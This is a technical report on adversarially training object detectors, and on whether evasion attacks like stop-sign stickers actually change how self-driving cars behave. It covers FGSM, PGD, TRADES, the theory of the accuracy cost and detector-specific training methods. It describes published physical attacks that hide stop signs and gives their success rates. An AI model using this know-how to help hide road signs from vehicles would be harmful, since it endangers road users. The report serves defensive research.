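# Adversarial training of object detectors against evasion attacks, and its cost to driving safety

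## Object detectors, evasion attacks and adversarial training

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("stop sign", "pedestrian") and a confidence score. Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems use detectors to find objects on the road that the car has to react to. An evasion attack changes the image, or the physical scene in front of the camera, so that the detector misses an object. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can make the detector miss the sign.

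Adversarial training defends a detector against evasion attacks by training it on inputs altered to raise its error, so that similar alterations stop working. This usually reduces its accuracy on ordinary images. In a car, the practical question is how the change in the detector affects driving, both under attack and in ordinary use. Most of the available measurements cover only the detector's output, not the later steps that lead to braking.

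### From image to boxes

*Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the layout shared by most modern detectors into four parts. A backbone network turns the image into a grid of features, and a neck combines features from several scales. A classification head then scores the possible classes, while a regression head predicts the coordinates of the bounding box. Developers reuse the same backbones in many detectors, so an attack built against one detector can carry over to another.

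Detectors come in two broad designs. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) presented the standard example of a two-stage detector. Its first stage slides a small network over the feature grid and, at each position, scores nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes, called anchors. This objectness score estimates whether an anchor holds any object. About 300 of the resulting proposals go on to the second stage, which assigns a class to each and adjusts its edges.

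A one-stage detector skips the proposals. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, the first of a large family of detectors. It divided the image into a 7 × 7 grid and predicted two boxes per cell, 98 in all, in a single pass. Each box had a confidence value, which was the probability that the box contained an object multiplied by its expected overlap with the true box. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this overlap as the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Multiplying the confidence value by the class probability gave the final score.

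Both designs tend to produce several boxes for the same object. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Some current detectors no longer need this step. By default, the models in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) directly return at most 300 final boxes. They also have no separate objectness score. The dense version of their output holds four box coordinates and one score per class at each of 8,400 locations. An attack or training method that targets an objectness score therefore has to be rewritten before it applies to these models.

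To train a detector, engineers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand and add up the errors into one number, the loss. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, set out the usual three terms:

- Classification loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A stop sign scored at 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one scored at 0.05 adds 3.0.
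- Localization loss adds up the errors in the box's centre, width and height. A common form squares small errors and counts large ones in proportion, so that a single wild box does not swamp the rest.
- Objectness loss grows when the network gives a low objectness score to a box that holds an object, or a high one to a box that holds none.

An alteration that raises only the localization loss shifts the box but leaves the sign detected. To make the sign disappear, an attacker has to lower the classification or objectness score. "Raise the loss" is therefore more ambiguous for a detector than for a classifier, which outputs one label per image. Adversarial training methods for detectors differ in which loss terms they attack.

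### How mAP scores a detector

The standard score is mean average precision (mAP), and *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023) describes how to compute it. A box counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with a real object reaches a threshold, such as 0.5. Precision is the share of returned boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds.

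Suppose a small test set contains four stop signs, and the detector returns five "stop sign" boxes. Sort them by confidence and compute precision and recall after each one:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.70 | no | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.30 | no | 3/5 | 3/4 |

Average precision uses the highest precision available at each level of recall or beyond. Here, that is 1.0 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, then zero, because the detector never finds the fourth sign. The area under this stepped curve is the average precision for stop signs, 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. mAP is the mean of the average precision over all classes. On COCO, the usual benchmark, there are 80 classes, and the score is also averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50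 to 0.95. The YOLO26 models score between 40.9 and 57.5 out of 100 on COCO, depending on their size.

If an attacker hides the sign that scored 0.90, the average precision in the example drops from 0.69 to 0.42. But mAP can also fall when the detector misses nothing. If a true box measures 100 × 100 pixels and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 8,000 pixels and the union 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The prediction passes at the four lowest COCO thresholds and fails at the other six, although a car would still stop for the sign. When adversarial training lowers a detector's mAP by a few points, the loss may come from missed pedestrians, looser boxes or extra false alarms, and mAP alone does not distinguish between them.

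### What attackers change, and what they know

Evasion is one of several goals an attacker can have. In the taxonomy of Winter and colleagues, a vanishing attack erases objects from the detector's output, a mislabeling attack changes their class, and a fabrication attack creates detections where there is nothing. A vanishing attack can cause a car to run a stop sign, and a fabrication attack can cause it to brake hard on an empty road.

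Attacks also differ in where they make changes. A pixel-level attack can alter the whole image, but it can change each pixel by no more than a perturbation budget ε. When ε is 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the alteration is hard to see. The attacker needs access to the image after the camera has taken it. An adversarial patch covers only one area but can use any colours a printer can produce. The attacker sticks it on a sign or wears it on a shirt. Adversarial textures extend the patch over a whole surface, such as the cloth of a garment, so that the attack works from more than one side.

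A printed pattern has to keep working as distance, angle and light change, and some researchers once doubted that it could. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that signs which had fooled a classifier did not fool two common detectors. The paper argued that a detector has to find the bounding box itself, at any scale, so a pattern would have to work under a wide range of distortions.

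In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) designed a pattern to hide a stop sign from the detector YOLO v2. They optimized it over simulated changes of perspective, size and position, with a penalty for colours that print badly. YOLO v2 predicted 1,805 boxes per image, and the pattern had to keep the highest stop-sign score among them below the detection threshold. The poster version hid the sign in 85.6% of video frames in the laboratory and 72.5% outdoors. Small stickers hid it in 85% of frames in the laboratory and 63.5% outdoors.

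The strength of an attack depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the loss. A black-box attacker has neither, and can at most submit images and look at the results. They can get around this with a transfer attack, building the pattern on a surrogate network they have full access to and hoping it also works on the target. Eykholt and colleagues tested the poster they had built against YOLO on Faster R-CNN in this way, and it succeeded in 85.9% of laboratory frames but only 40.2% of outdoor ones. Transfer is the realistic case against a commercial car, because its software is closed. Defences should still be judged by white-box tests, since a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance fails once the weights leak.

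### FGSM, PGD and the min-max objective

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Write x for the image, y for the correct answer, θ for the network's weights and L for the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for every pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

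x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here is one step on four pixel values, with ε = 8:

| Pixel value | Gradient | Sign | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +0.003 | + | 128 |
| 200 | −0.020 | − | 192 |
| 64 | +0.0001 | + | 72 |
| 251 | +0.007 | + | 255 (259, cut to the maximum) |

The third pixel hardly affects the loss, but the attack still changes it by 8, because the budget limits each pixel separately and a smaller change to one doesn't allow a larger change to another. The loss rises by approximately the sum of each change times its gradient, which is about 0.21 for these four pixels. A colour image of 640 × 640 pixels has 1.2 million such values. Even if their gradients averaged only a millionth in size, the loss would rise by almost 10. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that attacks work because many tiny changes, all pushing in the same direction, add up to a large one. Random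 noise of the same size mostly cancels out. When they trained a digit classifier on noisy images, FGSM still caused errors on at least 86% of the test digits. Training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images reduced the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

One big step is a crude way to climb a curved surface. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

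xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection, which returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value. With α = 2, the pixel that began at 120 moves to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and projection returns a fifth step to 130 back to 128. If the gradient changes sign between steps, the pixel's value moves in the opposite direction, which cannot happen in FGSM's single step.

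Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula, which has become the usual definition of adversarial training:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of alterations the attacker may use, such as all those that change each pixel by at most ε, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the alteration δ that raises the loss most for the current weights. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the altered images. In practice, the training program alternates between the two. For each batch, it runs PGD against the current weights, replaces the original images with the attacked ones, and updates the weights once. Seven PGD steps add seven gradient computations to each update, so training takes roughly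 eight times as much computation.

If the inner maximum is small, the network resists every alteration in S, including ones nobody has thought of. The guarantee covers only S, so it excludes patches, which far exceed the per-pixel limit within their own area. Because PGD only approximates the maximum, the guarantee is empirical in practice.

A weak inner step can spoil the result altogether. At larger budgets, Mądry and colleagues found, networks trained on FGSM images alone learned to recognise that narrow set of images and had no resistance to PGD. Their PGD-trained classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was right on 87.3% of clean images, where ordinary training of the same network gave 95.2%. Its accuracy on attacked images, with ε = 8, depended heavily on the attack:

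| Attack on the PGD-trained classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, transferred from a normally trained copy | 86.0% |
| PGD, transferred from a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD with 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

These results are from 2017, and later classifiers do better, but they show a problem that matters for the rest of this report. An attack made for an undefended network barely lowers the accuracy of the defended one, so testing with only that attack would give a robust accuracy of 86% when the true figure is at most 46%. Researchers therefore call for adaptive attacks, which are designed against the defended model with knowledge of the defence.

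### One missed stop sign

All the numbers so far describe a network's output, which later stages of a self-driving car's software then use. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on the AI in self-driving cars, lists the main stages. Perception finds and follows objects, localization places the car on the map, prediction estimates where others will move, and planning chooses a path and speed, which a controller turns into steering and braking. Some cars replace much of this with a single network that goes from camera to path. The survey treated such designs as demonstrations, a view that is now dated, but the effects of an error are still easiest to trace in the modular design.

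Suppose a car approaches an attacked stop sign at 30 mph, and the detector misses the sign in one frame. The detector's output goes to the tracker, the software that links detections across frames. A typical tracker opens a record of an object after a few detections in a row and deletes it only after a longer run of misses. Apollo, Baidu's driving software, opens a record after four detections and deletes it after six misses. The planner works from these records, so if the tracker already has a record of the sign, the planner still schedules a stop at the line despite the missed frame.

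The distance at which the detector misses a sign matters as much. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop, so a miss at 60 metres is harmless if the detector finds the sign at 30 metres, and a miss at 5 metres comes too late to change the outcome. The attack has to make the tracker delete its record of the sign by the time the car reaches the last point at which it can still brake. Only misses within a limited stretch of road before that point matter, and this stretch is called the system-critical range.

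Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published attacks change a vehicle's behaviour. They printed attacked stop signs, filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each stretch. They then fed those rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, planner and controller. At the component level, meaning the detector's output alone, the five attacks hid the sign in between 5.2% and 71.2% of frames. At the system level, meaning what the vehicle does, the car still stopped every time at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

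One of the attacks on YOLO v3 shows why. It hid the sign in 53.1% of frames overall, but mostly at long range. Between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign 90.4% of the time, and at that rate the chance of six independent misses in a row is less than one in a million. The simulator treated misses as independent, but on a real road a bad angle or glare would spoil several frames together and make the tracker more likely to lose the sign, so the zero probably understates the risk somewhat. And when the same researchers redesigned the attacks for the critical range, the simulated car ran the sign in most runs.

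Commercial cars can be even harder to fool in this way. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested transfer attacks meant to hide signs from four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle, 28 had no effect, though at least one attack worked every time against a particular function. A likely reason for the failures is that many of these systems remember a detected sign until the car has passed it, however long that takes. A hiding attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the system could detect the sign. The same design makes it easier to trick the car with a sign that isn't there, because a single false detection is enough.

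The field nevertheless produces mostly component-level results. Shen and colleagues report that 90.5% of the works they surveyed evaluated the component and only 25.4% evaluated the system. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), an early attack on YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN, defined success as the share of video frames in which the detector fails, which became a common metric.

The same gap applies to the defence. If a tracker already compensates for most missed detections, a detector that resists attack in more frames may not prevent any more collisions. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. The tracker may compensate for that loss too, or the loss may occur where the car needs the accuracy. In the 2023 road footage, YOLO v5 detected an unaltered sign in every frame between 15 and 20 metres, while YOLO v2 detected it in only 31.3% of frames. If adversarial training reduced a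 detector's range in a similar way, the car would have less room to brake at every stop sign, whether or not the sign had been attacked.

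## Theory: why robustness can cost accuracy

Researchers disagree about why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. If the loss comes from the images themselves, a carmaker has to decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up for protection, but if it comes from too little data or poor training methods, better engineering could remove it. Almost all of the theory concerns classifiers, and applying it to detectors takes further steps, several of which are guesses.

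### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built an artificial task in which the cost is unavoidable. Each example belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1, and a classifier has to work out the class from d + 1 numbers, called features:

- The first feature is reliable. It equals y with probability p, here 95%, and −y otherwise.
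- The other d features are weak. Each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

In a picture of a stop sign, the reliable feature might be the eight-sided outline, and the weak ones might be faint patterns in colour and texture.

If d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 leaves the mean at 0.03 but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the average has the right sign 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses only this average is more accurate than one that uses only the reliable feature.

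Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06, twice the mean of a weak feature. When y = +1, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature, which shifts its mean to −0.03, and the average of the weak features then gives the wrong label 99.87% of the time. A change of 0.06 cannot turn the reliable feature from +1 into −1. Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training of a simple linear classifier puts no weight on the weak features, which leaves it with 95% accuracy, attacked or not.

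Their main theorem covers every possible classifier for this task. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most δ · p/(1 − p) whenever ε is at least 2η. With p = 0.95 the multiplier is 19:

| Clean accuracy | Upper limit on robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.87% | 2.5% |

The figure of 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. After an attack, the weak features point to the wrong class, while the reliable feature still points to the true class 95% of the time. On clean data, the same disagreement occurs in the 5% of cases where the reliable feature is wrong and the weak features are right. A classifier can't distinguish the two situations, so if it follows the reliable feature, it gets the 95% right under attack and the 5% wrong on clean data.

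The theorem holds even with unlimited data and a network of any size, but it requires a reliable but imperfect feature, weak features whose values overlap between the classes, and a large enough budget. It is proved only for the artificial task. Its extension to photographs is a hypothesis, though the accuracy figures fit it. When Tsipras and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 2, 4 and 8, clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% respectively.

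In this model, the choice of classifier also depends on how often attacks occur. The classifier with 99.87% clean accuracy makes fewer errors overall than the robust one until attackers target about 4.9% of examples. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that a self-driving car will meet mostly ordinary signs and few attacked ones. But an attacker can choose the sign where a miss does the most harm, so counting all errors equally undervalues the robust classifier.

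### What the weight in TRADES controls

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, based a training method called TRADES on this conflict. They start by writing robust error as the sum of clean error and boundary error. Clean error covers images the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. Boundary error covers images it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so an attack can change the predicted class.

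The TRADES loss has one term for each part:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's output on the clean image, and x′ ranges over all images within the budget. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is small when no allowed alteration changes the output much, whether or not that output is correct. The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues has a single term, which compares the output on the attacked image with the true label.

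The weight 1/λ sets how much stability counts against accuracy. Zhang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Raising it further to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. On handwritten digits, an easier task, clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point over the whole range. An engineer can use the weight to choose a balance between clean and robust accuracy, but more data or another network could still produce a better trade-off.

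### Well-separated images and limited data

Yang and colleagues disputed the premise that the classes overlap. They measured the distance between each image and its nearest neighbour from another class, defined as the largest difference in any single pixel value. The closest such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set is 54 apart on the 0 to 255 scale, far more than an attacker with a budget of 8 can change any pixel. The classes in three other image sets were also separated by more than twice the usual budget, once they set aside a few duplicate or very noisy images.

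Yang and colleagues then proved that if classes are separated, a classifier can have perfect clean and robust accuracy. It measures the distance from an image to each class and picks the nearest. An attack with budget 8 leaves the image at most 8 from its own class and, at CIFAR-10's spacing, at least 46 from any other. But measuring these distances exactly requires every image that could belong to each class, and no training set contains them all. The spacing measurements also come from finite samples, and a larger sample could contain closer pairs from different classes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap between samples and the full distribution.

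The proof suggests that the loss of accuracy may come from the training rather than the images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images, so much of the resistance it had learned did not carry over to new images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the clean accuracy of TRADES on a set of house-number photographs from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, dropout did not improve the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training.

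Limited data can cause a loss of accuracy even when a perfect rule exists and every added example is correct. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) proved this for linear regression without noise. In a simplified version of its example, there are two inputs and the output equals the first, so the true weights are 1 and 0. Suppose the ordinary training data contain no information about either weight. A learner that picks the smallest weights consistent with its data will choose 0 and 0. If it is then given one correct example in which both inputs and the output are 1, it will choose 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. If the inputs have variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

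On this account, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as data grow, and Raghunathan and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had instead found, most clearly on handwritten digits, that adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few examples and reduced it with many. Raghunathan and colleagues studied robust self-training as a remedy. An ordinary network labels many unlabelled images, and a second network then trains adversarially on these and the original labelled images. They proved that this removes the loss in their linear setting. With 500,000 extra images for CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary network given the same extra images reached 96.4% clean accuracy, so a gap of 4.6 points remained.

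### Does robustness need larger networks?

Fitting n data points takes roughly n adjustable parameters. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that fitting them smoothly takes about n · d, where d is the number of dimensions of the data. A smooth fit has a small Lipschitz constant, which is the maximum rate at which the output can change as the input changes. For a network with p parameters, this constant is at least on the order of √(nd/p), so halving the lower bound takes four times as many parameters. A network too small for a smooth fit can still fit its training data, but only with steep slopes that an attacker can exploit.

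The proof assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the network's training error is below the noise level, and that its weights are not enormous. It also assumes isoperimetry, which means roughly that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on most of the data. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in robustly trained networks of the time. They call this estimate speculative because it depends on a guess at how many dimensions photographs really have.

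Later results both lower and raise the number of parameters that robustness may require. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that without the isoperimetry assumption, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) found that about n · d parameters suffice for robustness on training images, but robustness on new images can require a number that grows exponentially with the dimension, even when a simple boundary separates the classes. This weakens the reply from Yang and colleagues, because a perfect classifier may exist and still be too large to build. The paper conjectures that this also explains the gap Yang and colleagues measured between training and test images.

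Experiments offer, at best, suggestive evidence that larger networks are more robust. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a drop of about 13 percentage points in attack success rate. Most of those attacks were random noise, masks and image corruptions, which are much weaker than PGD using the network's own weights.

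### Is the cost unavoidable? Results since 2025

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) makes the strongest recent argument against an unavoidable loss of accuracy. It compares the decision boundary of the best robust classifier with that of the most accurate classifier possible. If the boundaries can take any shape, the distance between them is at most proportional to ε when the most accurate one is smooth, and to √ε when it has corners. A small budget ε therefore moves the boundary only a little.

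Morris and colleagues say the result of Tsipras and colleagues is about linear classifiers, but the main theorem in that paper covers all classifiers. The two results don't conflict, because the newer one requires data spread continuously over the space, while the reliable feature in the older model takes only two values. The newer guarantee also needs at least 10¹⁵ examples for a budget of 0.1 in ten dimensions, and a small photograph has thousands of dimensions.

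Meanwhile, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proved that a fixed loss of clean accuracy remains even with unlimited data, except in one special case. The proof covers a simplified type of network and classes that follow overlapping bell curves, much like the weak features above. Whether enough data removes the cost therefore depends on the assumptions made about the data.

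Tests on real images suggest that current methods lose more accuracy than necessary. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, identified the CIFAR-10 training images whose classification an attacker could change with a tenth of the usual perturbation size. Training on weaker alterations of these images raised clean accuracy and left robustness almost unchanged, but weakening the alterations of the remaining images badly damaged robustness. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, found that in an adversarially trained network, successful attacks shift the output scores less than failed ones do. They conclude that training pushes too hard for unchanged scores on difficult images. A simpler explanation is that the attacks succeed on images so close to the decision boundary that a small shift in the scores changes the classification.

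### From labels to boxes

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies to any yes-or-no decision, including whether a region of an image contains a stop sign. Nobody has proved that the evidence for a stop sign divides into reliable and weak features, as the theorem requires. The theorem also does not cover predicting box coordinates, which is a regression problem.

Detector training also adds up several losses, so a stability term like the one in TRADES needs a separate weight for each. *Purifying, Labeling, and Utilizing* (2025) notes that detectors commonly use the same features for classification and for box coordinates, and that this hurts the detection of small objects. Features that make classification robust could make the box edges less precise, and training would then have to balance the losses against each other as well as clean accuracy against robustness. This is a conjecture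 that the proofs above don't address.

Low contrast weakens the separation argument more than small object size does. Yang and colleagues measure distance as the largest change in any one pixel, so a tiny sign with strong contrast still puts an image far from the same scene without the sign. But if haze leaves a distant sign within 16 levels of its background at every pixel, changing both scenes by at most 8 levels per pixel can make them identical.

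Greater distance could increase or decrease the accuracy lost to robustness. Suppose a nearby sign covers 100 × 100 pixels and each pixel is one weak feature, as in the example with d = 10,000. (Real pixels are not independent, so this is only an illustration.) At three times the distance, the sign covers about 33 × 33 pixels, close to the 32 × 32 limit below which *Data Augmentation For Small Object using Fast AutoAugment* (2025) counts an object as small. The weak features together are now right only 84% of the time. If the outline remains 95% reliable, the best classifier on clean images reaches about 96%, and a robust classifier that gives up the weak features loses one point. If blur reduces the outline's reliability to 80%, the best classifier reaches about 89%, and the robust one loses nine points.

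Measurements show that small objects are easier to attack. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) reports that attacks reduced mAP 10% to 20% more for small objects than for larger ones in older detectors such as Faster R-CNN and YOLO v3. The gap was smaller in newer designs. These drops come from attacks, so we can't infer from them how much adversarial training would reduce accuracy on clean images of the same objects.

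*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) contains the closest theoretical result. It defines an example as hard when its useful signal is smaller than the attacker's budget, and proves in a simplified model that adding more hard examples to adversarial training raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them. A faint, distant pedestrian may well be a hard example. If so, adding such pedestrians to the training set would improve ordinary detection at long range but make it easier to attack. To check this, researchers would have to measure the share of objects detected at each size and contrast, on clean and attacked images, before and after adversarial training.

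## Adversarial training methods for detectors

The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues uses a single loss, but a detector has two or three. Researchers who adapted adversarial training to detectors between 2019 and 2022 therefore had to choose which loss the training attack should increase. Three of the founding methods differ mainly in that choice, and two others separate clean from attacked images inside the network. All five train on small changes to every pixel, while training on printed patches developed separately. All five were also evaluated by mAP on single images, so none of their results covers a tracker or a moving car.

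### One attack per loss

Zhang and Wang developed the earliest of these methods in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019). They worked mostly with SSD, a one-stage detector that has no objectness score and treats "background" as one more class. SSD's loss is the sum of a classification loss and a localization loss.

Zhang and Wang (2019) found that a detector's classification and localization losses affect each other. An attack that raises only the classification loss also makes the boxes less accurate, and an attack on the localization loss also causes wrong labels, because both tasks use features from the same backbone. Yet the gradients of the two losses often have opposite signs at individual pixels. Suppose that brightening a pixel by one level raises the classification loss by 0.003 and lowers the localization loss by 0.004. FGSM on the summed loss then darkens the pixel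 by the full 8 levels the attack allows. This raises the localization loss by about 0.032 but lowers the classification loss by about 0.024, which makes classification easier.

Zhang and Wang avoided this by attacking each loss separately. For every training image, their algorithm does the following:

1. Shift each pixel by a random amount within the budget, ε = 8.
2. From there, take one FGSM step that raises the classification loss and, separately, one that raises the localization loss. This gives two attacked images.
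3. Compute the full detection loss on both and keep the image with the higher value.
4. Update the weights on that image. The clean image plays no part in the update.

If the classification attack produces losses of 4.0 and 0.9, and the localization attack produces losses of 1.8 and 2.0, the totals are 4.9 and 3.8, so the detector trains on the image from the classification attack.

They tested the method on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 object classes, and compared it with simpler choices of training attack. The scores are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

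| Training images | Clean | Classification attack | Localization attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Classification attacks | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| Localization attacks | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| Attacks on the summed loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| The stronger of the two single-loss attacks | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

Training on localization attacks alone kept 5.2 points more clean mAP than training on classification attacks alone, but the resulting detector was weaker even against localization attacks. It also scored lower against DAG (17.2, compared with 28.0 for the detector trained on classification attacks), a published attack that assigns wrong labels to the candidate boxes and adjusts the image until the detector returns those labels.

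Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, later found that classification attacks raised the classification loss much more than localization attacks raised the localization loss. In adversarially trained detectors, the boxes stayed roughly in place under attack while the labels often changed. Classification is therefore the weaker part of the detector, which may be why attacks on it make better training images.

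The poor result for the summed loss is harder to explain. FGSM treats the loss as locally linear, and under that assumption a step on the sum should raise the total loss more than a step on either part, even when the parts' gradients conflict. Li, Chen and Hu (2023) retrained both versions in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, and the two versions' scores differed by about one point at most. The original gap may come more from training details than from conflicting gradients.

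Training with a single FGSM step can also produce a network that resists FGSM but not PGD, as Mądry and colleagues described. Zhang and Wang's detectors did not show this weakness. They scored about the same as the number of PGD steps increased, perhaps because of the random shift in the first step of the algorithm.

On COCO, the method lowered SSD's mAP on clean images from 39.8 to 27.8 and raised it from 2.8 to 16.5 under an attack on both losses. YOLO v3 trained the same way scored 24.0 on clean images and 21.5 under attack. Zhang and Wang list small objects among the remaining failures. In driving, small objects include distant signs and pedestrians.

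### Spreading the attack over objects and classes

SSD's ordinary loss sums the losses of all candidate boxes that match a real object and divides by the number of those boxes. In *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, Chen, Kung and Chen (2021) identified two problems with using this loss for an attack. A box's classification loss is −log p, where p is the probability the detector gives the correct class. This loss has no upper limit, so an attack can keep raising it for an object the detector already misses. Classes with many boxes also outweigh classes with few in the total. Both problems leave some objects almost untouched by the attack, so training on it does little to protect them.

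Their attack maximizes a different loss:

L = (1/C) Σ_c (1/n_c) Σ_j [ min(l_cls, 6) + min(l_loc, 6) ]

C is the number of classes in the image, n_c is the number of boxes that match objects of class c, and j runs over those boxes. The cap of 6 keeps the attack from focusing on one object indefinitely. Since −log p reaches 6 when p is about 0.25%, lowering the probability further doesn't increase the loss, and the remaining gradient comes from other objects. The averages give each class equal weight. In a street scene where 18 boxes match cars and 2 match a pedestrian, the pedestrian accounts for 10% of the ordinary average and 50% of this one. Only the attack uses the balanced loss; training still updates the detector's weights with the ordinary loss.

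Chen and colleagues compared this class-wise training with their own faster version of Zhang and Wang's method. On PASCAL VOC, class-wise training had a clean mAP of 51.3 and the older method 46.6. Under a ten-step classification attack, their mAPs were 22.4 and 22.1. A variant that capped the losses of individual objects without balancing the classes did slightly better than both, with 51.8 clean and 22.9 under attack. Class balance mattered more on COCO, where a typical image contains more objects of more kinds. The class-wise version scored 14.2 under attack, while the variant without balancing scored 10.0. However, the class-wise version was only 1.2 points ahead of the older method under attack, and its clean mAP was 0.5 points lower.

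The trained detector was more robust for some classes than for others. Under the class-wise attack, its average precision was 43.5 for cars, 33.8 for bicycles and 31.6 for people, but only 10.0 for bottles and 3.3 for cows. Part of this spread is probably because some classes are harder to detect even without an attack.

The cap also affects the balance between clean and robust accuracy. In a simpler version that capped each image's total classification and localization losses, a cap of 2 gave an mAP of 53.5 on clean images and 19.1 under the classification attack, while a cap of 6 gave 43.0 and 21.8. Training with no cap gave 46.9 and 17.3, both lower than with a cap of 2.

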